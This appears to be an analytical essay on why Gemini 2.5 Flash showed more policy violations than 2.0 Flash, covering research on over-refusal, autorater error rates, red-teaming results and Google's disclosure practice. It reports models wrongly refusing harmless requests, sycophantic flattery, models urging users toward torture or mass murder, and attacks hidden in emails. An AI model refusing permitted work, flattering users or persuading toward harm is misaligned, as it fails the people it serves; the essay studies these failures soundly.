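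Results from other Gemini models give some reason to doubt that a given gain in instruction following always brings the same rise in violations. Google DeepMind reports that, with thinking off, 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 29.7 points on Instruction Following over 2.0 Flash-Lite, while its text violations rose by only 1.2 points. The May preview of 2.5 Pro improved on both scores compared with 1.5 Pro.

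### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In the statistical model, harmless and violating requests overlap because of the numbers chosen for it. Researchers have studied where the overlap comes from in real models. They can't retrain Gemini, so they mostly experiment on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their results can show how over-refusal arises in those models, but not whether it arose the same way at Google.

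The early explanation for why models refuse harmless prompts was that they react to alarming words. *XSTest* (2023), a collection of test prompts, attributed this to "lexical overfitting", or too much sensitivity to particular words and phrases. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Meta's Llama 2 responded that the question was "not meaningful" and didn't answer it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to refuse more toxic prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a programmer's question about how to kill, or stop, a Python process.

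Some requests are harder to classify than that. *OR-Bench* (2024), a larger benchmark of automatically generated prompts, includes a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter would find the same answer useful. A model with better reading comprehension will handle the balloon request correctly, but it still can't tell who is really asking about shoplifting, so developers have to decide when it should answer such requests.

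*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traced over-refusal to the harmless wording in harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases like "Can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also associate those phrases with refusal.

To test this, they took harmful training prompts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm while keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. They then tried the harmless versions on an "uncensored" Llama 3, a copy that someone had altered to refuse very little.

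Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions of harmful requests. After training only on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused every harmless version. With 80% of the training weight on harmless examples, it still refused 71%. With looser paraphrases that dropped details such as the filing cabinet, the refusal rate fell to 45%, so the model was more likely to refuse a request the closer it was to the harmful original.

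The same study found a regression like Google's in a small-scale experiment. When the harmless part of the training data was about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With only 248 harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones, it refused 1%, but the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set and from zero to between 2% and 3% on two others. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their figures may miss refusals that were worded differently.

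Those stock phrases may be part of the cause. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four open models that had no previous instruction training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Most refusals in such data open with an apology and then explain the problem. Kim and Kim trained some copies of the models on the full refusals and others on the explanations alone.

Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the safe prompts from *XSTest* after training on full refusals, and 71% after training on refusals with the apology removed. Moving the apology from the beginning of the refusals to the end raised the rate to 60%, about two thirds of the gain from removing it.

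Kim and Kim argue that the apology is nearly identical for every harmful prompt, so the easiest thing for a model to learn is which words tend to come before it. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

None of this quite explains why a model goes on refusing harmless prompts when its training data includes the right answers to them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the weights. For a harmless prompt that looks harmful, they define a margin: the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A small training step on harmful prompts changes this margin by approximately

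η⟨*g*<sub>refuse</sub> − *g*<sub>help</sub>, *g*<sub>harmful</sub>⟩

Here η is the step size, *g*<sub>harmful</sub> is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two gradients would train the model to refuse the harmless prompt or to help with it. The angle brackets measure how closely two gradients align. If the harmful gradient aligns more with refusing than with helping, the result is positive, and the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless prompt.

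Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The gradients from harmful prompts also pointed in similar directions, so they added up, while those from the harmless look-alikes were more scattered. The network's representations of the two kinds of prompt were visibly separate at the thirteenth layer but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The evidence for this overlap is weaker than the evidence from the gradients because it comes from two-dimensional plots of a space with many more dimensions.

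Gemini 2.0 Flash fits this pattern, since Google found it much safer on text than 1.5 Flash but much less helpful. The refusal of "Do I sound Italian?" may have a similar cause. Google wants its models to refuse to guess things about people that a photo can't support, and that caution may have carried over to voices.

### When the correction spreads too

Learning to answer some prompts can carry over to others, just as learning to refuse can. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that a model that learns to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse can, under some conditions, also become more willing to answer harmful ones. This would explain how refusing less leads to breaking more rules, a step that Google's June wording leaves out.

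Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied the conflict in a different setting, where a model uses software tools on someone's behalf. Safety here means avoiding damage while carrying out mostly legitimate requests, such as not deleting important files when a user asks for help freeing up disk space. Plaut trained four open models for safety alone, helpfulness alone, one after the other, or both at once, and tested them on simulated tasks.

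Across all these runs, the safer models were less helpful, and a straight line fit the results with an R² of 0.77. Training for safety and helpfulness together produced a model on the same line. But some attempts in the training data scored well on both, often because the model gathered information and then offered the user a choice before acting. The tasks therefore didn't force a trade-off, but training still failed to avoid one.

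Plaut also found that 84% of the safety gained in a first round of training remained after a second round aimed only at helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only about two thirds of its predecessor's safety gain in English, though it is a new model and not 2.0 Flash with another round of training.

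## Were the extra violations real, and how serious were they?

Google DeepMind wrote in the June 2025 card that a manual review of flagged content had found the extra violations to be "overwhelmingly" either mistakes by the autorater or not serious. The real but "not egregious" violations came mainly in response to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful text, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

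This is plausible. The novelist who wants a speech for a fascist mayor is the sort of user that 2.0 Flash would probably have refused and 2.5 Flash learned to help, and an automated judge could easily flag the mayor's opinions in a speech that a human reader would pass. But the claim would be true whether 5% or 95% of the extra flags were false positives. At 95%, there was hardly any regression, while at 5%, nearly all of it was real and Google simply found it tolerable.

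Google hasn't published how many answers the reviewers read, how many were of each kind, who the reviewers were, or whether they worked on the model. It also hasn't published any of the answers or defined "egregious". In the card's table, the label "non egregious" appears beside the text and image regressions but not beside the small multilingual one. A footnote in the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, has "No egregious losses reported" for the rises in image violations and in violations in other languages, which is firmer than "overwhelmingly" because it leaves no room for exceptions.

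Google's public list of rules forbids sexually explicit content, but the reviewers found sexually suggestive content, which is milder. Either the full policy is stricter than the public list, or some of these answers broke no rule and were false positives.

The reviewers looked only at responses the autorater had flagged, so they could remove false positives from the violation count but not add violations the autorater had missed. The effect on the regression also depends on whether they reviewed 2.0 Flash's flagged responses in the same way. Suppose the autorater flagged 10% of the old model's responses and 18.7% of the new one's, and half the flags were wrong in each case. The corrected rates would be 5% and 9.35%, which shrinks the regression to about 4.4 points, but the violation rate would still have risen by 87%. False positives make the proportional increase smaller only if they are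 more common among the new model's flags than among the old model's.

### The same sentence in later model cards

Google has kept using the sentence about manual review. For each card, the table shows the largest rise in any of the three violation tests or, if none rose, the smallest improvement.

| Card | Date | Worst result, in points | Review sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | +12.9 (images) | Full |
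| 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | +3.7 (text, thinking on) | Full |
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | +0.1 (other languages) | Short |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 0 (images) | Short |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 0 (images) | Short |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | +1.17 (text) | Short |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | +5.4 (other languages) | Short |

The full version for 2.5 Flash-Lite is word for word the same, including the mention of historical fiction, although it describes a different model. The short version ends after "not egregious" and leaves out the kinds of content. The sentence about reviewing losses now also appears in model cards for larger models, such as Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

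For 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Google reported that losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, even though no violation test had got worse. Both could be true, because a model can do worse on some prompts while doing better on more of them, and reviewers could still examine the ones where it did worse. But in the 3.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind also put the label "non-egregious" beside a 0.8-point rise in unjustified refusals. The label apparently covers declining a reasonable request as well as writing something hateful, which makes its meaning even less clear.

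Google's reassuring statement is some evidence that 2.5 Flash passed an internal check, but very weak evidence of how comfortably it passed. Google publishes cards for models that it releases, and it would presumably hold back a model that failed the review, so every card would probably contain this verdict, even if the model only just passed. The details about sexual and hateful text deserve more weight because Google dropped them for later models, which suggests that somebody wrote them with the 2.5 models in mind.

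### How false positives can raise the score

An autorater's mistakes can produce an apparent regression even if the model never breaks a rule. As a made-up example, suppose the autorater wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and never flags a refusal. An old model answers 60% of the test prompts and a new one answers 90%, all harmlessly. The measured violation rate rises from 3% to 4.5% because the new model gives more answers that can be wrongly flagged.

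That is only 1.5 points. The autorater would have to flag 29% of the added answers to produce the whole 8.7-point text regression this way, and 43% to produce the 12.9-point image regression. The 30-point rise in answers is a guess, but a plausible one, since Instruction Following rose by 33.5 points on a different set of prompts.

The step from the April preview to the final version is harder to explain by an increase in answers alone. Instruction Following rose by only 3.4 points, while text violations rose by 4.6. If the share of safety prompts answered also grew by 3.4 points, flagging every additional answer would have raised violations by only 3.4 points. Either the final version answered many more of the safety prompts than its Instruction Following score suggests, or its answers to prompts the preview already accepted were worse, or at least the autorater rated them worse.

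There is also a less obvious effect that works against Google. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a judge's raw score as a mixture of correct and mistaken verdicts. For violation rates, the relationship is

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *θ* is the true rate, *q*₁ is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and *q*₀ is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge. The paper illustrates the bias with a judge that makes 30% of one kind of error and 10% of the other. The multiplier would then be 0.6, and a measured regression of 8.7 points would correspond to a real one of 14.5.

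So a judge that errs equally often on both models makes a real regression look smaller. A judge can create a false regression only if its error rates differ between the models, as they do when one model refuses more and refusals are easy to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when evaluators measure a judge's error rates once and apply the same correction to two models with different rates, the corrected comparison can point in the wrong direction with high apparent confidence. Google would therefore need human labels for a sample of answers from each model, including some that the autorater passed. Its manual review may already have produced some of these labels.

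### How often automated judges are wrong

Google doesn't publish its autorater's error rates, but other researchers have checked similar judges against people. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses, or 13.7%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. It tended to flag responses for their topic even when the content was fine. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged 352 responses to harmless but sensitive prompts, about 7.8 times as many as people did, with a false-positive rate of 23.4%.

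The next table applies these rates to Gemini. It again assumes that 2.5 Flash answered 30 more prompts in every hundred, which is an invented figure, and that the autorater catches every real violation and never flags a refusal. If *R* is the real increase in violations per hundred prompts and *f* is the false-positive rate, the published regression equals *R* + *f*(30 − *R*).

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Real part of the 8.7 points on text | Real part of the 12.9 points on images |
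|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| 13.7% | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| 23.4% | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 29% | 0 | 5.9 |

If Google's autorater has error rates like those in the two studies, false positives would account for between 40% and 75% of the text regression. That supports Google's explanation, though it would still leave 2 to 5 points of real violations. The image regression is harder to attribute to false positives, if the card's figure is right and not the much smaller one in the technical report. However, the studies' error rates come from other judges and other kinds of content. Google's autorater may be more accurate, but hateful speeches in historical fiction are probably among the hardest things to judge.

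Automated judges can also be too lenient. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with human labels on 200 responses. They agreed on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had passed a response that people considered unsafe. With a judge like that, human checking would increase the violation count. Google writes about reducing both false positives and false negatives.

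Agreement figures of around 90% may also be too optimistic for adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from open models under attack, and their accuracy often fell close to chance. It varied with the attack, the topic and the model that had written the response. The task was unusually hard because the sample contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. But Google's reviewers were also reading flagged responses, so many false positives there would not be surprising. The variation between models is a bigger problem for the published scores, because the autorater could score 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash differently even when their answers are equally harmful.

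The language of an answer can also change a judge's verdict. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated the same English responses into five languages and tested whether each of six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept its verdict. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts scored 0.80 on topics such as violence and crime, but only 0.46 on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The test had no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. Still, it is another reason not to read much into the card's multilingual change of 1.55 points.

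### What Google's other tests add

The assurance evaluations gave a better result than the development tests. Google DeepMind reported that 2.5 Flash had "similar safety performance" to 2.0 Flash on the content policies, including child safety. The model team never sees the prompts used in the assurance evaluations, so it can't have tuned the model to them.

Google gives no numbers, and "similar" could cover a change of several points. Google DeepMind wrote "similar or improved" for 2.5 Flash-Lite a month later, and has repeated the phrase for newer Flash models. The phrase may be missing from the 2.5 Flash card by accident, but its absence hardly suggests that the model had become safer.

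*Gemini 2.5* is more positive, reporting that the 2.5 family had lower violation rates than the 1.5 and 2.0 families in most modalities (types of input). The family includes 2.5 Pro as well as Flash, so this could be true even if Flash alone had regressed a little. Image prompts had the highest violation rate, although the paper describes the overall rates as low. That fits the card, where images show the biggest regression, but a high rate doesn't show that the rate had risen.

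A real regression on the development tests and a "similar" assurance result can both be true. In the earlier invented example, violations rose by 30 points on requests for sexual or hateful fiction, which made up 29% of the development prompts, so the overall regression was 8.7 points. If such requests made up only 3% of the assurance prompts, the regression there would be 0.9 points. Google's account of where the violations clustered makes something like this quite likely. In that case, the assurance result is good news about most harmful content but little evidence about hateful or sexual fiction.

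A regression would be most alarming in child safety, where the evidence is somewhat better. The team reported that the 2.5 models met or improved on launch thresholds set by experts. A model can get worse and still meet a threshold, but this and the "similar" result together make a large regression on child safety unlikely.

For automated red teaming, in which Gemini models attack the model under test, the Gemini Team published these rates in *Gemini 2.5*.

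| Violations found | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, dangerous-content violations rose by 1.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 7%, while unhelpful replies fell by almost a fifth. Google doesn't say how many attacks it ran on each model. With 1,000, the margin of error on the rise in violations would be nearly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. With 10,000, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and the rise would probably be real.

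The rise technically conflicts with the team's statement that it had "not observed increased violations" outside requests for sexual or hateful content, but the conflict is small at most. More importantly, results for dangerous content, which includes instructions for causing harm, worsened much less than the overall text score, if they worsened at all. This supports Google's claim that the regression was narrow. But the published red-teaming results don't cover sexual content or hate speech, the two areas where Google concedes that violations increased, and they don't cover harassment or medical advice either.

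Red teaming also differs from a fixed test because the attackers adapt to their target. 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash therefore faced different prompts, and the rates reflect how easily an attacker could find a failure, not how often the two models fail on the same request. The attackers are also rewarded by automated judges, so they may learn to draw out answers that the judges misclassify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns of this problem with attacks that use a judge's score as feedback. Such errors could inflate both models' rates, possibly by different amounts.

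Google also listed human red teaming among the tests for 2.5 Flash, but the card has no results from it. By December 2025, Google DeepMind had added a short section of these results to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. A similar section for 2.5 Flash, with the number of real violations people found in each category, would have been more useful than the sentence about manual review.

### Other explanations for the rise

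Changes to the tests explain some of the confusion about the size of the regression, but they are a poor explanation for the regression itself. If Google ran both models on the new test, harder prompts could have revealed a difference that the old ones missed, but that difference would still be real. The changes could have created a false regression if Google had compared 2.5 Flash's score on the new test with 2.0 Flash's score on the old one, but that would be a basic error, and nothing in the documents suggests that Google made it.

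Visible reasoning is a more promising explanation. A model's reasoning about whether to refuse might include material that its answer would leave out. Google found slightly more violations in the assurance tests when the thinking was visible, but the 2.5 Flash-Lite card allows a better check because Google DeepMind tested that model with thinking on and off against the same baseline. Text violations rose by 1.2 points with thinking off and by 3.7 with it on, but violations on image prompts fell by 0.4 points with thinking off and by 5.6 with it on.

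If thinking had the same effect on 2.5 Flash, it would account for 2.5 of the 8.7 points on text. The image regression would be harder to explain, because thinking should have lowered the image score by about 5 points. Flash-Lite is smaller and may behave differently, and Google doesn't say whether the autorater saw its thinking or only its final answers. But thinking alone is unlikely to have caused the regression.

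The new model may also be better at writing what people ask for. A weak model that tries to write a hateful speech may produce something too vague to break a rule. The Gemini Team reasoned similarly in *Gemini 2.5* about attacks hidden in emails. One attack succeeded 52.0% of the time against 2.0 Flash-Lite and 68.0% against the larger 2.0 Flash, and the team attributed the smaller model's apparent advantage to its lower capability.

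Ability should matter most for images, since a model that misreads a picture can't carry out a request that depends on it. On Vibe-Eval, a test of image understanding, 2.0 Flash scored 56.4%, the April preview 62.0% and the final version 65.4%, and image violations also rose at each step. But turning on Flash-Lite's thinking raised its Vibe-Eval score from 51.3% to 57.5% while its image violations fell. Better image understanding evidently doesn't have to make a model less safe, perhaps because the model also gets better at noticing when a picture is part of a harmful request.

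If some of the extra violations came from 2.5 Flash's greater ability, they are still real, even if it attempted forbidden requests no more often than 2.0 Flash did. A page of convincing racial abuse breaks the rule whether the older model refused to write it or attempted it and failed. To tell these cases apart, Google would have to report how often each model attempted the forbidden requests and how often human reviewers agreed that the result broke a rule.

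## How did outsiders test and criticise the release?

The regression became news on 2 May 2025, when the technology site TechCrunch reported the figures for the April preview. A Google spokesperson confirmed to the site that 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash on the text and image tests. TechCrunch also tried the new model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The model wrote essays in favour of replacing human judges with AI, weakening due process in the United States, and allowing widespread government surveillance without warrants.

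These essays probably broke none of Google's six content rules, even though they make the model sound dangerous. The closest rule is the one against dangerous content, which covers encouraging suicide and giving instructions for causing harm. An essay arguing for fewer warrants does neither. A student assigned that side in a debate might ask for one, and under Google's "Help the user" aim the model should write it.

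As TechCrunch described them, the three essays are evidence of permissiveness, not of violations. An accurate autorater would have passed all three, so essays like these can't explain a real rise in Google's violation rate. They also don't show a change in behaviour, because 2.0 Flash might have written them too. A differently worded request could produce a violation, since an essay in favour of warrantless surveillance of one ethnic group, for example, could easily become hate speech.

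Some people will still dislike a model that argues for mass surveillance on request, perhaps because it makes propaganda easy to produce. Their objection is to Google's rules, which don't forbid political advocacy, so 2.5 Flash could follow them perfectly and still write all three essays.

### SpeechMap

TechCrunch tried a handful of requests, while SpeechMap, a volunteer project that relies on donations, sends each model about two thousand requests for contentious writing and records how often it complies. The volunteers say people increasingly use AI to write, search and argue, so a model that refuses a topic narrows what its users can express. They object, for example, to models that avoid criticising certain governments or resist satire. Their data and code are public.

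An AI judge labels an answer complete if it does what the user asked, a denial if it refuses, and evasive if it avoids the task without openly refusing. In a later update, SpeechMap reported that of about 569,000 answers from 269 models, 64% were complete, 28% were denials and 7% were evasive. Evasive answers are the hardest to judge. Some models refuse a request and then write exactly what the user wanted.

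News reports in May 2025 cited SpeechMap's scores as a sign that 2.5 Flash was much less likely than 2.0 Flash to refuse such requests. Google doesn't run SpeechMap, although some coverage treated it as one of the company's own tests. The scores therefore give outside support to Google's statement that the new model refused less.

With about 2,100 answers per model, chance would rarely shift a score by more than two points. The choice of judge can matter more. When the volunteers replaced GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast, a cheaper model from Elon Musk's xAI, about 5% of the verdicts changed. The share of complete answers moved by an average of only one point across models, but it fell from 82.5% to 74.6% for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. A large gap between the two Flash models would probably remain under a different judge, but a gap of a few points might not.

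A SpeechMap score also depends on how the model is run. Grok 4.20, another xAI model, completed 98.2% of the requests with its reasoning on and only 62.6% with it off. 2.5 Flash might show a similar gap with its thinking on and off. xAI also raised an earlier model's score from 77.5% to 94.1% by changing its system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's request. So a higher score doesn't prove that post-training made 2.5 Flash more willing to complete requests, though that is the most likely explanation.

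SpeechMap and TechCrunch examined much the same behaviour, but SpeechMap counts it as a success. Its volunteers don't treat a score of 100% as the goal, and they acknowledge that the requests most models refuse probably produce the most offensive answers. Some of those answers might break Google's hate speech rule, yet a model gets no credit for refusing to give them. A rising score could therefore reflect a few real violations as well as many essays that Google allows.

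Later Google models seem to have stayed fairly permissive. Google ranked seventh of 19 developers when SpeechMap started its leaderboard, and third after the judge changed.

### Safety tests that covered both models

The most direct outside check on Google's figures is *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from November 2025 that tested both Flash models on text, images, audio and video. Its scores come from a jury of five other AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each juror rates an answer from 0 (no risk) to 10 on nine kinds of risk, such as hate, crime and misinformation. The jury's score for risk *i* is a weighted average,

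*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *λ*<sub>*l*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*,*l*</sub>

where *r*<sub>*i*,*l*</sub> is the rating from juror *l*, and *λ*<sub>*l*</sub> is larger for jurors that did better on earlier safety tests. The benchmark then averages each risk over all the answers to one type of prompt and combines the nine averages:

*R*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *γ*<sub>*k*,*q*</sub> *r̄*<sub>*q*</sub>

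Here *k* is the kind of risk the prompts target, and the weights *γ* sum to 1. Risks close in meaning to the target get more weight.

The final score, where lower is safer, combines nine risks, so a seriously harmful answer can still score low. If all nine had equal weight, an answer that scored 9 for hate and 0 for everything else would get a final score of 1. The results below are therefore less reassuring than they look on a ten-point scale.

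| Type of material | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.46 | 1.73 | +19% |
| Chinese text | 0.56 | 0.59 | +5% |
| Images | 0.89 | 1.14 | +28% |
| Audio | 1.37 | 1.13 | −17% |
| Video | 2.15 | 2.41 | +12% |
| Average | 1.29 | 1.40 | +9% |

The pattern is similar to the one in Google's model card, with worse results on English text and images and little change on text in another language. Risk rose proportionally most for images, which slightly supports the large image regression in the model card over the much smaller one implied by the technical report. 2.5 Flash also had the highest image risk of the nine models tested and the second-highest risk on English text. But 2.0 Flash already ranked third-highest on both, so the older model was not very safe by this measure either.

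The jury only partly agreed with human raters, so these results need some caution. On 936 answers that people had also rated, the jury's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings and an average error of about 1.4 points, roughly five times the difference between the two Flash models on English text. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a systematic error wouldn't. If the jurors rate any answer on a sensitive subject as riskier than a refusal, they would mark down 2.5 Flash for being more willing to answer, just as Google's autorater might.

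The nine risks also go well beyond Google's six rules. They include copyright and "political sensitivity", so an essay in favour of warrantless surveillance could raise a model's risk score without breaking any Google rule. The description of the method also has at least one mistake. It refers to the "officially released weights" of every model, but Google has never released Gemini's weights. *OutSafe-Bench* is decent evidence that an outside test can find a regression in the same places as Google's, but it can't confirm the regression's size.

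In *The Granularity Gap*, independent researcher Keough (2026) compared the models on sycophancy, or how far they go to please the user. Keough wrote 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement with something false or unethical. In one, a user claims to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and demands to hear that it's a breakthrough. One of the Gemini models replied, "You are a visionary."

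A Gemini 3 model scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and 2.5 Flash averaged 1.71, but those averages include tests in which the model had instructions to resist false claims. On demands for praise without such instructions, the gap was much wider, with 2.0 Flash averaging 2.77 and 2.5 Flash 3.66. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.64 on the same demands.

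Keough's experiment doesn't confirm the regression, because telling someone that Blellow is a breakthrough breaks none of Google's content rules. The praise could have a related cause, since a model that has learned to give users what they ask for may also praise them when they ask for it. But the experiment can't show whether that happened.

The study's closest measure to a violation rate is how often models refused or corrected requests for help with unethical plans. The 2.0 models did so 95.7% of the time, and the 2.5 models 93.1%. This small decline is in the same direction as Google's results, but the 2.5 group includes 2.5 Pro, which was more sycophantic overall than 2.5 Flash.

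Keough acknowledges that the AI judge's sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of human raters, on 73 answers chosen because the judge had been unsure about them. The five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, scored each generation of Gemini lower by nearly the same amount, about half a point, so the comparison between generations is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

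The study also found that a short instruction to put honesty before agreement cut the eight models' average score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. A developer who noticed more flattery after replacing 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash could probably have removed most of it with a few sentences in the system prompt.

Outside tests can also miss a regression because of the prompts they use. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a testing tool from the company Aymara that turns written rules into adversarial prompts. For sexually explicit content, Contreras told the tool not to write fictional or narrative prompts, because the aim was to imitate realistic attempts at misuse. Google found its extra violations mainly in creative writing. A model could get much worse at handling love scenes in historical novels and still get the same score on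 a test like this.

Contreras also used only 25 prompts for each of ten rules, so one answer changes a rule's score by four points. Google's text regression in the April preview was about the same size, at 4.1 points.

### How cautious was 2.0 Flash?

Google's explanation depends on the claim that 2.0 Flash refused too many harmless requests. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, supports that claim. It includes four tests of over-refusal, in which a higher score means fewer wrongful refusals. A later edition, *aiXamine* (2026), has scores for a newer model that it lists only as Gemini 3.

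| Over-refusal test | 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OKTest | 91.4 | 98.9 |
| OR-Bench | 64.5 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard | 96.6 | 98.8 |
| XSTest | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Average | 85.4 | 94.4 |

Grok 3 and GPT-4o have identical scores in both editions, so the tests probably didn't change. The comparison leaves out 2.5 Flash, and the table can't show how much of the improvement came with the 2.5 generation. 2.0 Flash did well on XSTest, with its alarming words, but badly on OR-Bench, which has harder cases like the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting.

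Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly refused about 35% of the prompts in OR-Bench, and Google's model card implies that it fell short on at least a third of the Instruction Following test. The two tests use different prompts and the similar figures may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that the model refused many borderline requests it could have answered.

2.0 Flash wasn't unusually cautious, though. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost the same on OR-Bench, at 65.9, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 20.3. Its contemporaries Grok 3 and GPT-4o scored 98.0 and 92.6. Whether Google had a serious over-refusal problem depends on which of these models one thinks 2.0 Flash should have resembled.

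In a different kind of test, 2.0 Flash was one of the least cautious models. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would try to talk someone into a belief or an action. They told each model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who initially disagreed. Another AI model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The study counted attempts whether or not they worked, because an argument that fails on one person may succeed on another.

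The 600 topics ranged from harmless opinions to 100 that almost everyone would consider harmful, including mass murder, torture and human trafficking. On most of those 100, 2.0 Flash persistently tried to persuade the user. Kowal and colleagues argue that such messages clearly break Google's policies. This seems right, because Google's rule against dangerous content would be nearly meaningless if it allowed a model to urge someone to attack strangers.

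The way a request is framed may explain how a model could refuse a third of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still argue for torture. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for help with the 100 harmful acts, it refused every time, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 cases. Safety training probably includes many direct requests for help and far fewer conversations in which the model has to argue a case. 2.0 Flash may have had the same gap.

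Google reports that 2.0 Flash was much safer than 2.5 Flash, and it probably was on prompts like Google's. But 2.0 Flash did so badly on harmful persuasion that a successor could hardly do worse. Kowal and colleagues didn't test 2.5 Flash on harmful persuasion and used it only as an alternative judge.

The larger 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on about a third of the harmful topics, so the 2.5 generation may have improved here. But in the follow-up *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro went along with almost every harmful request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 went along with almost none. Only 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini had been more compliant than Gemini 3 Pro.

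### The dispute over disclosure

TechCrunch's article appeared during an argument about whether Google was publishing its safety results on time. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, Google had committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the results of its risk assessments.

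A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the model had gone through development and assurance evaluations before its release. The spokesperson didn't dispute that a model card was due and said a report with more safety information was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro card was six pages long and came out about three weeks after the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Their article appeared on 17 April, the day Google opened the first preview of 2.5 Flash to the public. News outlets covered the Flash card about two weeks later, so developers were again using a model before most people could read about its safety.

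The criticism continued after Google published the missing card. In late August, Fortune (2025) covered an open letter in which British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google had published its full technical report by then, so the lawmakers were mostly objecting to the weeks in which people could use 2.5 Pro without it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also promised to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, took part in testing.

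Much of this dispute is about what counts as a release. Anyone could use the early versions that Google called "experimental" or "preview", and a harmful answer from one of these does as much damage as one from a final version. A company could reasonably want to finish its tests before writing them up, but if Google had enough results to decide to let the public use the model, it presumably had enough to write a short model card.

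The Flash regression is different because the public knows about it only through Google, and no outsider had reported it before the model card came out. *OutSafe-Bench* followed half a year later and reported a rise from 1.46 to 1.73 on an unfamiliar scale, which few people would have paid attention to without Google's figures. Google also printed the regressions in red in a table when it could have left those rows out.

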